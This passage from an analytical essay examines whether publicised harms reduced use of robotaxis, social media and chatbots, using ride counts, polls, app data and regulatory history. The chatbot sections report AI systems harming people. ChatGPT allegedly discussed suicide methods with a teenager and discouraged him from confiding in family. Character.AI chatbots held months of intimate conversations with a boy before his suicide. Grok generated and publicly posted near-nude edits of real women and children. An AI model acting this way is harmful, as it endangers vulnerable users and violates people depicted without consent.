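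*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) attributes Cruise's exit from the market to the injury. General Motors cited the cost of expanding and growing competition. Both accounts can be right, since a company with no permit in its main city and no fare revenue has a much weaker case for another few billion dollars in funding. But the permit suspension also punished Cruise for how it dealt with the regulator, so a more candid company might have survived the same accident.

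No ride figures exist from a period when people knew about the dragging and could still choose Cruise. The public learned about it on the day the permits were suspended, and the service ended within the week.

Waymo's figures are the nearest substitute, because it offered a similar product in the same city. Waymo announced that it was providing more than 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and more than 100,000 in August 2024. In March 2024, five months after the accident, another California regulator let Waymo expand into Los Angeles. If the accident put people off robotaxis in general, the effect was too small to stop a tenfold increase in rides, though some of that increase probably came from Cruise's former customers.

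The accident may still have slowed adoption a good deal. Cruise had been carrying passengers in several cities and preparing to enter more, and in some of those cities it took years for another company to start service. A comparison of customer behavior would miss those lost rides, because people there had no robotaxis to choose or refuse in the meantime.

### What 17 events did to the incident record

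Abraham and colleagues also tested whether 17 events changed the monthly number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The events were three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three launches of new services. They compared the six months before each event with the six months after, measuring incidents in standard deviations from the monthly average. None of the changes was statistically significant after they corrected for running multiple tests.

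This analysis counts the incidents that reached the database, so it can't show whether people or companies used self-driving cars less. It is a weak test even for incidents, because the database held no self-driving incidents in 57 percent of months and never more than four in the later years. The Tempe death and Uber's decision to stop testing happened in the same month, so the method gives the same result for both (a fall of 0.68 standard deviations) and can't separate the effect of the death from the effect of Uber's response.

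Press coverage can also distort the incident database. Incidents in the database rose slightly after Cruise stopped driving, because press coverage had surged. California requires companies to report every collision, and in those reports Cruise's collisions fell to almost nothing. Over the whole period, the correlation between the two series was only 0.12.

The same paper gives one rough figure for adoption: the scale of self-driving deployment grew about a hundredfold between 2014 and early 2025. That period includes all three fatal crashes and the end of Cruise.

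### Riders and non-riders in 2026

Waymo gave a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. This was 50 percent more than in September 2025, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of state figures in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Across the United States, Waymo was already giving nearly half a million paid rides a week in January (Kothari, *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*). By September it was operating in 13 metropolitan areas (The Last Driver License Holder, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), and in October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

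Weekly rides in California fell from a peak of about 330,000 in April to an average of about 288,000 in July and August. Hubbard thinks this was because Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months. The timing supports him, since rides jumped again after Waymo returned to freeways at the end of July. The pause made the service worse for customers who wanted a quick trip to the airport, so rides could have fallen even if accidents hadn't changed anyone's view of its safety.

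It is harder to rule out that accidents reduced demand earlier in the year. Growth in California slowed during the first quarter, and in January a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica during school drop-off hours. Kothari notes that, according to the federal road-safety regulator, the child suddenly came out from behind a parked SUV. Nobody has shown that the injury kept riders away, and the new peak in April makes a large or lasting boycott unlikely, though a small one could easily go undetected in these numbers.

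Ride counts are also a poor measure of demand when a company has too few cars. If ten people want each available ride and an accident scares off two of them, the number of rides stays the same. Waymo probably had too few cars for much of its early growth, but this became less true in 2026. In the third quarter, 48 percent of the miles Waymo drove in California had no passenger aboard, up from 41 percent in the second. Hubbard's possible explanations include a fleet that had outgrown demand, preparations for new areas, and disruption from the freeway pause. If Waymo now has spare cars, ride counts after its next serious accident will show any loss of demand more clearly than they did after earlier ones.

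Public opinion hardly softened as the number of rides grew. According to Teslarati, AAA found 54 percent of drivers afraid in 2021, 55 percent in 2022, 68 percent in 2023 and 66 percent in 2024. AAA pointed to highly publicised crashes, but the Cruise accident could not have affected the 2023 figure, which AAA published seven months earlier, in March. Fear was slightly lower in the first poll after the accident. Puma reported in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that about six in ten drivers were still afraid in 2025 and 13 percent would trust a self-driving car. In April 2018, just after the Tempe crash, 20 percent had said they would trust one. Fear was also higher in 2018 than in 2025, because far fewer people were unsure.

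Other polls had similar results. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers grew less comfortable with robotaxis over those six years but more comfortable with automated trains. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll from May, 55 percent of Americans said they would not want to ride in a driverless car. Pew found 56 percent in 2017, with a slightly different question. In the YouGov poll, 65 percent thought a car driven by an average person was safer than a driverless one, and 7 percent thought the driverless car was safer.

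Most people surveyed in these polls are not among the riders counted in the ride records. Bishop's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that 5 percent of adults had ridden in one and 71 percent would be uncomfortable doing so. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates widely, only 5 percent of residents had recently used a driverless taxi service, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). In an August 2025 YouGov poll, 78 percent of Americans said they would pick a taxi with a human driver if cost and convenience were equal, and 9 percent would pick a driverless one. A company whose customers are about 5 percent of the population could therefore grow substantially by attracting only people who prefer driverless taxis.

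A crash can thus frighten most of the public without reducing Waymo's ridership much, if the people it frightens were not going to ride anyway. Polls of riders are the most relevant to adoption, and they find much less fear. In Bishop's survey, 40 percent of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5 percent of those who hadn't. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults for *America meets the self-driving car* and found that 72 percent of riders would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 percent of non-riders. Riding may reassure people, but confident people are also more likely to try it, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

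### Tesla's drivers

Tesla's customers face a different choice, because most of them own a car that can partly drive itself and decide on each trip whether to let it. Tesla reported about 1.1 million active users of Full Self-Driving, its more advanced driver-assistance package, at the end of 2025, up from about 800,000 a year earlier. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered the company to pay $243 million over a 2019 death involving Autopilot. The verdict did not stop the growth, though Tesla was also gaining new owners who could sign up. These figures count accounts, so they would miss drivers who became nervous and used the system less often.

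On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October it began to consider a complaint that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The complaint involved no crashes. Neither step took the cars off the road.

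### Recalls, permits and laws

A recall of self-driving cars usually means a software update, not taking the cars out of use. Such recalls may make the cars safer, but riders would barely notice them. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Avride after 16 crashes, and in August Avride recalled 223 vehicles that might change lanes without leaving enough room. The company was to update all of them by the end of that month, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Reports of illegal passing continued, and by November 2026 NHTSA was investigating whether the fix had worked on a fleet of nearly 2,900 cars, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School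 Bus Problem* (2026).

Regulators can take self-driving cars off the road immediately by suspending a permit, because a few companies own the fleets. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with deepfake software, which no authority can recall because thousands of anonymous people have copies. But the suspensions of Uber in Arizona and Cruise in California each applied to only one company, and its rivals could keep operating.

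Changes to the law were smaller. Arizona had stopped requiring a human in self-driving cars shortly before the Tempe crash, and it did not reverse that decision. In December 2018, Waymo began carrying paying passengers in the suburbs of Phoenix, including Tempe. California's first rules allowing tests with nobody in the driver's seat took effect as planned, two weeks after Herzberg's death.

The Tempe crash may have helped block a law that the industry wanted. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have exempted many more self-driving cars from existing safety standards. The Senate's version stalled and died at the end of 2018. Some Democratic senators had been resisting it on safety grounds before the crash, which probably strengthened their objection. The crash drew attention to the dangers of self-driving cars, but it did not lead to a national safety law.

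The clearest new federal rule came in 2021, when NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes involving self-driving and driver-assistance systems. That was three years after the death in Tempe and followed a series of Autopilot crashes, so no single death explains it. The agency loosened the reporting requirements in 2025.

After the Cruise accident, California passed a law in 2024 that lets police report a driverless car's traffic violations to the state, since there is no driver to ticket. The law took effect in July 2026. The following month, the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego.

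## Did known harms reduce the use of social media?

Most people who worry about social media also use it, so their worries could show up directly in usage records. By comparison, most Americans who fear self-driving cars have never ridden in one. Social media was also one of the first AI products to reach billions of people, since machine-learning algorithms choose much of what each user sees. The best tests are the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, which was about privacy, and the internal Facebook documents revealed in 2021, which were partly about teenagers' mental health. No one has traced a large, lasting fall in use to either.

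### Cambridge Analytica

In 2015 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan, working with the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, built a personality quiz that ran on Facebook. About 270,000 people logged into it. It also collected data about their Facebook friends, for a total of 87 million records, as Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*. Facebook banned the quiz late that year but did not tell the users. When the Guardian and the New York Times broke the story in March 2018, hundreds of thousands of tweets carried the hashtag #DeleteFacebook.

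After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Morris (2018), in *Survey*, reported that 9 percent of 1,000 American Facebook users said they had deleted their accounts over privacy. Domanski's *Facebook has lost 1.8m Aussie users since the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal* gave a figure of 12 percent for Australia. The 1.8 million is 12 percent of Facebook's estimated 15 million Australian users. Consumer Reports found that one in ten American account holders had stopped using Facebook after this scandal or a later one, but MarTech's *Survey* put the share who deleted it at only about 1 percent.

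Some of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "delete". In a Pew Research Center poll from May and June 2018, 26 percent of American users said they had deleted the Facebook app from their phones in the past year, and 42 percent had taken a break of several weeks or more. Someone who deletes the app still has an account and can open Facebook in a browser. Some of the breaks must have happened before the scandal, since the question covered a full year.

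A better test is to ask the same question before and after. In Pew's telephone surveys, 68 percent of American adults said they used Facebook in January 2018, and 69 percent said so a year later. If a tenth of users had left for good and nobody had replaced them, the second figure would have been about 61 percent. Most people who said they had quit must have come back, never fully left, or been replaced by new users.

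Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress in April 2018 that the company had seen "no meaningful impact" on activity, according to Social Media Today. Unlike pollsters, Facebook had complete records, but it also had a reason to reassure investors, and less than a month had passed since the story broke. The company's later figures showed more people logging in each day and each month over the year to March 2019. These counts can stay high even if people use Facebook less, because one visit a month makes someone a monthly user. DataReportal's *Digital 2018* (2018) points out that some people may have logged in only to change their privacy settings.

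App rankings seem to give conflicting evidence of how people reacted. In the American Google Play store, Facebook fell 27 places to 36th in the download ranking between 6 and 21 March, but by 25 March it was 5th, higher than before the fall. In Britain it dropped from 12th to 58th and recovered to 15th within days. DataReportal found that Facebook was still the most used app in both countries. The scandal may have put off new users for a couple of weeks, but downloads don't show how many people left, and some of the rebound may have come from people reinstalling an app they had just deleted. The usage ranking could also miss departures, because Facebook could have lost many users and still been first.

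The best evidence for a real decline comes from the analytics firm Mixpanel. Hern (2019), in *Facebook Usage Falling After Privacy Scandals, Data Suggests*, reported the firm's finding that likes, shares and posts on Facebook had dropped by almost 20 percent since April 2018. More than half of that drop came within a month. Activity recovered a little over the summer, then fell again in the autumn and winter, when Facebook faced several new scandals. The data start in the first full month after the news, so they miss any immediate reaction.

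Other causes could explain much of the Mixpanel figure. Likes, comments and shares had already fallen by a third between 2015 and 2016, according to The Conversation. In January 2018 Facebook also began showing people more posts from friends and fewer from publishers, which DIGIT suggests may have reduced activity. The Week's *Why are so many Britons leaving Facebook?* reports that Facebook lost about a million monthly users in Europe in the second quarter of 2018, and that its finance chief blamed the loss entirely on the EU's new privacy law.

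Mixpanel's and Facebook's figures can both be right, because a person who keeps logging in but stops posting lowers Mixpanel's figure and not Facebook's. On all these measures, few people left Facebook for good. Many probably became less active, but activity was falling before the scandal, and nobody has worked out how much the scandal added to the decline.

Even people whose own data had gone to Cambridge Analytica reacted only mildly. In April 2018 Facebook told users whether they were affected, and Schlackl and colleagues surveyed 380 American users just before and just after. Compared with the other respondents, the 104 victims became less inclined to keep using Facebook, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Their trust in the company fell by a similar amount. Six months later, among the 183 people who answered a third survey, these differences had disappeared. The comparison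 can't measure the effect of the scandal as a whole, because the non-victims had been exposed to the same news.

### Teenagers after the 2021 documents

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. On one slide, the company's researchers wrote that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that for each of 11 other problems, including loneliness and sadness, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The slide reported what girls believed about Instagram, which may differ from its effect on them. But it was damaging for the company, which had known about these answers and kept them private.

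Teenagers kept using Instagram after the documents came out. Pew found that 62 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 used it in spring 2022, about half a year later, up from 52 percent in 2014–15. Use may have dipped briefly in late 2021, but there was no lasting collapse. In *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, Faverio and Sidoti (2025) surveyed 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025 and found that use of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had stayed fairly stable in recent years. The share who said they were on TikTok "almost constantly" rose from 16 percent in 2022 to 21 percent in 2025. Girls, the main subject of the documents, were still more likely than boys to use Instagram.

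Meanwhile, the share of teenagers who told Pew that social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age rose from 32 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in autumn 2024. Only 14 percent in the 2024 survey thought it was bad for them personally, which may be one reason teenagers kept using it. In the same survey, 44 percent said they had cut back. Both that figure and Pew's usage figures are self-reported, but embarrassment would make teenagers understate their use, so it can't explain why reported use held up.

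Teenagers can abandon a platform in large numbers. The share using Facebook fell from 71 percent in 2014–15 to 31 percent in 2025, and nearly all of the drop came by 2022. They could move to Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok, and their friends were moving too. Adults stayed, and YouTube and Facebook were still the platforms they used most widely in Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026).

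### How much harm does social media do?

Perhaps people stay on social media because the harm is small, though researchers disagree about whether it is. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers, especially girls, since the early 2010s. He cites the timing, similar trends in several countries, and the sleep and time with friends that phones displace. Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers reply that the correlations between use and poor mental health are weak, and that unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online. Techdirt's *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright* (2026) calls the alarm a moral panic.

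Experiments can separate cause from correlation by paying randomly chosen people to stay off a platform. The largest so far, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. It offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the groups differed only in the length of the deactivation and the payment. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the previous four weeks.

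The long break improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The Facebook effect was a little over a fifth of the 0.27 standard deviation improvement from the average psychological intervention in one review. The benefit of the Instagram break seemed larger for women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

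These results make a large effect on most adults' moods over a few weeks unlikely. They are much weaker evidence against Haidt's argument, because the study included nobody under 18 and could not detect harm that builds up over years. It also took individuals off a platform while nearly all their friends stayed on. If social media harms teenagers partly by changing how a whole school spends its time, taking one student off it won't undo that harm and may leave the student lonelier. A study of Facebook's spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when whole groups of students joined at once, found that its arrival worsened students' mental health, though Facebook was then a very different product without a news feed.

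Using phone records from the deactivation study, Allcott and colleagues found that people who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. A scandal that led users to boycott one platform would therefore probably do little to reduce the total time people spend on their phones.

### Why people use apps they wish did not exist

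People may also stay on social media because they would be worse off if they left while others stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students, using real money.

The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They would later draw a random offer, and a student would get it only if it was at least the price they had named. Students who exaggerated could miss an offer they would have accepted, so they had a reason to answer honestly. TikTok users wanted $55 on average, and Instagram users wanted $47. When the researchers told students that all the other participants at their university would also be asked to deactivate, the averages fell to $39 and $37, presumably because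 an app is less useful with fewer friends on it.

The last question was about a deactivation that would cover every participating student at the university, including the person answering. On average, users were willing to pay $24 for this to happen on TikTok and $6 on Instagram, although they had wanted to be paid about $50 to leave on their own. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users were willing to pay for the group to leave together.

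Fear of missing out was the most common reason these users gave for staying, and the main reason for 76 percent of them on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*). As a check, the researchers asked about map apps, which people can use without their friends. Five percent wanted to live in a world without map apps, compared with 57 percent for TikTok and 58 percent for Instagram.

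The exact amounts are uncertain, partly because only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have liked social media less than those who refused. The TikTok answers are also hard to reconcile, since only 33 percent of its users said they would prefer a world without it. Some may have wanted to take a month off with their friends and then return to it. Students also thought the campus-wide deactivation might not happen, but those who thought it more likely valued it more, so that doubt probably didn't create the result.

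An example with invented numbers shows why bad news might not make anyone leave such a trap. Suppose each person's wellbeing is −20 if everyone uses an app, −70 if they alone stay out, and 0 if nobody uses it. Then news that the app is harmful takes 20 off the wellbeing of anyone who uses it.

| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the app | −20 | −40 |
| One person stays out alone | −70 | −70 |
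| Nobody uses the app | 0 | 0 |
| What one person gains by using it when everyone else does | 50 | 30 |
| What each person gains if everybody quits | 20 | 40 |

Everyone believes the news and is worse off for it, but nobody leaves, because using the app is still 30 points better than being left out. The news would have to make using the app more than 50 points worse before anyone quit alone. It has still doubled what each person would gain from getting rid of the app, so it could create support for a ban. A researcher looking only at user numbers would miss this effect and conclude that the warning had failed.

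The news also makes it easier for a group to leave. Suppose that staying out hurts less when fewer people use the app, so that it gives a person −70*X*, where *X* is the share of others using it. Suppose too that using the app is worth −20 before the news and −40 after it, however many others do. Staying out is then the better choice when

$$-70X > -20 \quad \text{before the news, or} \quad -70X > -40 \quad \text{after it}$$

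Before the news, the remaining users want to quit only once *X* falls below 2/7, which means about 71 percent must quit first. After the news, the threshold rises to 4/7, so only about 43 percent must quit first. Some parents already try to organise this kind of joint exit. In the American "Wait Until 8th" campaign, families promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, and the pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same school year have signed.

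Unlike the users in the example, real users can also stop posting but keep reading, so they avoid some of the harm and still see invitations. If many did this, activity would fall while the number of users stayed about the same, which is roughly what Mixpanel and Facebook reported after Cambridge Analytica.

### Laws and verdicts

People who can't easily leave social media on their own may express their worries through politics instead. *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Anderson, 2026) describes a poll in which nearly six in ten American adults supported such a ban. Only 20 percent opposed it, according to *Majority of U.S. adults support social media bans* (Hutchinson, 2026). These adults wanted to restrict children rather than themselves, so the poll is not quite an example of the collective trap.

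The Cambridge Analytica scandal had two fairly quick results. In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. California passed a privacy law in June 2018, three months after the story broke, but a property developer named Alastair Mactaggart had already been collecting signatures to put a similar law to a public vote, so the scandal helped an existing proposal. The EU's privacy law took effect in May 2018, but it wasn't a response to the scandal because the EU had adopted it two years earlier.

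The 2021 documents took longer to have an effect. A bill to protect children online reached the US Senate within months of Haugen's testimony and passed 91 to 3 in 2024, but that Congress ended without a House vote. Britain passed an Online Safety Act in 2023, but its government had published a draft before the documents came out, after years of campaigning by families, including that of Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14 in 2017 after seeing a great deal of self-harm material online.

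The documents probably mattered most in court. In November 2021 a group of state attorneys general began investigating Instagram's effect on young people, and two years later dozens of states sued Meta, Facebook's parent company. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child, and awarded her $6 million. These sums are small for a company with about $200 billion in annual revenue, but thousands of similar claims were pending, and families have since brought comparable cases over chatbots. The verdicts don't settle the scientific dispute over how much social media affects teenagers in general, because a jury decides only whether a company wronged particular people.

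Australia went furthest, with its parliament voting in November 2024 to bar under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms. The law took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms that don't take reasonable steps to keep children off face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no fines. The push began in South Australia, where the state premier, Peter Malinauskas, says his wife read the bestselling book *The Anxious Generation* and told him to do something about it. Bereaved parents and a newspaper campaign also pressed for a ban. No new disaster or leak prompted the push. The 2021 documents had made concern about children's use of social media more credible, but it took three more years, the book and organised parents to produce a ban.

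The Australian government reported that platforms had removed or restricted some 4.7 million accounts within about a month of the start date. That shows the companies acted, but it is a poor measure of how much less teenagers use social media. One teenager may have had several accounts, and some will have opened new ones with a false age or kept watching videos without logging in. Any effect on mental health will take longer to measure.

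The ban could work better than the deactivation experiments suggest, because a teenager whose classmates have all lost their accounts misses much less. But the classmates may all move to another app. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more if TikTok was banned for everyone than if they alone left it.

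## Do people and organisations drop AI systems after reported harms?

Most of the usage data show people keeping their chatbot after reported harms or moving to another one. Consumer chatbots are a fair test of whether known harms put people off AI, because people can leave them more easily than a social media platform. A chatbot works just as well if none of their friends use it, and it has several competitors, most with a free version. Lawyers have also kept using AI after embarrassing failures. Some public bodies have stopped, usually because a court, a regulator or a legislature stepped in.

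### Use and worry grew together

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, though Pew changed the question in between. In the 2026 survey, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, and 40 percent expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 16 percent who expected a positive one. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, although younger adults use chatbots more than older ones. People can worry about that effect and still find chatbots useful. Thirty percent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5 percent said chatbots hurt it.

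According to the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) by the research organisation NORC, the share of Americans who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 42 percent in August and 38 percent in November. The August poll ended two days before the parents of a dead teenager sued OpenAI. The share of non-users fell by about 2 percentage points a month before the lawsuit and about 1.6 points a month after it, a difference too small to detect with polls of 1,100 people.

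NORC also found that 80 percent of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20 percent of people who never used it. News of a harm may therefore mostly confirm the views of people who already avoided AI, as with robotaxis.

### Character.AI lost users and then went bankrupt

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, was especially popular with teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months in intimate conversations with its chatbots. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, calls the suit the first of its kind.

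Character.AI's user numbers fell substantially afterwards. It had 28 million active users in August 2024, according to Business of Apps' *character.ai Revenue and Usage Statistics (2024)*. The following year, its chief executive put the figure at 20 million a month in The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. By October 2026, the company was telling a bankruptcy court that it had about 12 million.

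But the decline began before the lawsuit. Appfigures' *How Big is Character AI, the Companion App That's Getting Sued* (2024) estimates that monthly downloads rose from about 1.1 million in early 2024 to more than 4 million in the summer, then dropped in September when school started. The 28 million figure therefore comes from the summer peak, and the number of users would probably have fallen that autumn anyway.

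In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). Monthly website visits still rose from 185.5 million in October 2025 to 194.4 million in January 2026, according to Similarweb figures collected by DemandSage. Some teenagers may have given a false age, or adults may have visited more often.

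The people who stayed on Character.AI seem to have used it more. Average use rose from 80 minutes a day in 2025 to about 120 in the bankruptcy filing. If both averages cover the same kind of user, total time on the service fell by only about 10 percent while the number of users fell by 40 percent. This calculation is rough because, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, the filing doesn't say whether the company measured either figure before or after the ban on teenagers.

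Nobody has published data on where Character.AI's former users went. DemandSage attributes the company's decline since 2024 to cheaper and more capable rivals, which would mean that many users switched to other AI products.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cites "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Monthly subscription revenue had risen from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, and advertising brought in another $2.5 million, but the company still lost $8 million to $9 million a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, blames the cost of running the AI, while Rijo adds that lawsuits and regulators had scared off investors. Both explanations are plausible, since a company that loses money every month depends on investors. The deaths probably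 hurt the company more through courts and investors than through the loss of customers.

Character.ai's product may well outlast the company. On 2 December 2026, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a buyer that had bid more than $32 million and planned to keep the platform running, subject to a court hearing the following week. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. Before the auction, 42 state attorneys general tried to block a sale because of children's private chats, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

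### ChatGPT grew more slowly after a suicide lawsuit

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had taken his own life in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The case received worldwide coverage, and seven more suits over suicides and delusions followed in November.

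ChatGPT kept growing. Its head, Nick Turley, whom Willison (2025) quotes, said in early August that it was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March. It had about 900 million in late February 2026, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026), and nearly a billion by late July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The growth rate fell sharply, however:

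| Date | Weekly users | Average monthly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | |
| Early August 2025 | 700 million | more than 8% |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | just under 4% |
| Late July 2026 | nearly 1 billion | about 2% |

OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of 2025. That target gives a rough idea of how ChatGPT might have grown without the lawsuits, though companies often miss ambitious targets for ordinary reasons. The lawsuits could have contributed to the slowdown, but ChatGPT was also running out of new people to reach, and Google's Gemini was taking a growing share of the market. People were not abandoning AI in general, since visits to generative AI websites rose 70 percent in the year to May 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*.

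Individual users also became more active. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people who opened accounts between October 2025 and May 2026, after the Raine lawsuit, sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after joining than at the start. The analysis excludes under-18s, so it can't show whether teenagers became more careful or their parents made them stop using ChatGPT.

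Some adults campaigned to keep GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT that the lawsuit blamed. OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025 but brought it back for paying customers within days because users complained that its replacement felt cold. Users campaigned again when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, by which time the lawsuits were well known. These users were a small minority. The families said that the warmth these users valued had made the model dangerous.

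### Grok gained users during its scandal

Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it would edit photographs of real women and children to make them look nearly naked. Grok posted many of these pictures publicly on X, Musk's social network. Most of the victims were not Grok users, so users had no reason to stop using it for their own safety.

Grok's share of the American market rose from 14 percent in December to 17.8 percent in January, according to *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share* (2026), a Reuters report in The Financial Express. An analyst cited in the report thought promotion on X was the main reason. Kantrowitz (2026) notes that downloads surged just as news of the images broke. The coverage may have worked as advertising, since people who wanted such pictures could learn from it where to get them. Grok's daily use worldwide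 was 56 percent higher in the first quarter than in the previous quarter, according to Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* (2026).

Grok's downloads fell after X restricted the tool, from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. Social Media Today connects the drop to X's decision to limit some functions to paying users. Aaj TV's *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reports that daily app users also fell, from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April, while rival chatbots grew. The restrictions more likely drove away people who had come for the images, along with others who didn't want to pay. Some users may have left out of disgust, but downloads peaked in the same month as the outrage.

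### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

The best evidence of users leaving a chatbot in protest comes from a dispute over military contracts, not from an AI-caused harm. On 27 February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let Claude be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which it said had similar limits. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT. Its Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers after the news, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

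Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent on the Saturday, to almost four times the previous day's very low number. The number of Americans using the app each day was only 2 percent lower than a week earlier. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, found that weekly uninstalls peaked in mid-March at about 200 percent above average, so the reaction lasted longer than one weekend.

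Many of those who left seem to have moved to Claude, which had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. The May edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that Claude's share of American chatbot app users rose from 1.5 percent in January to 13.1 percent in April. Total daily use of chatbot apps was 3.8 percent higher in April than in February, so there was no sign that people were abandoning AI in general.

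ChatGPT's market share fell from 45.3 to 38.1 percent in those months, but the campaign probably doesn't explain the whole loss. The March edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that ChatGPT's share had already fallen from 57 to 42 percent between August and February, mostly because of Gemini. If the two sets of figures are comparable, ChatGPT lost share no faster after the boycott (about 2 percentage points a month) than before it (about 2.5). The boycott may have affected where departing users went more than how many left.

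Claude also gained more share than ChatGPT lost, so it must have taken some from other apps. Some people probably chose Claude because they liked Anthropic's refusal rather than because they objected to OpenAI's deal. In Lee's figures, Claude's American downloads rose 37 percent on the Friday, the day before ChatGPT uninstalls surged.

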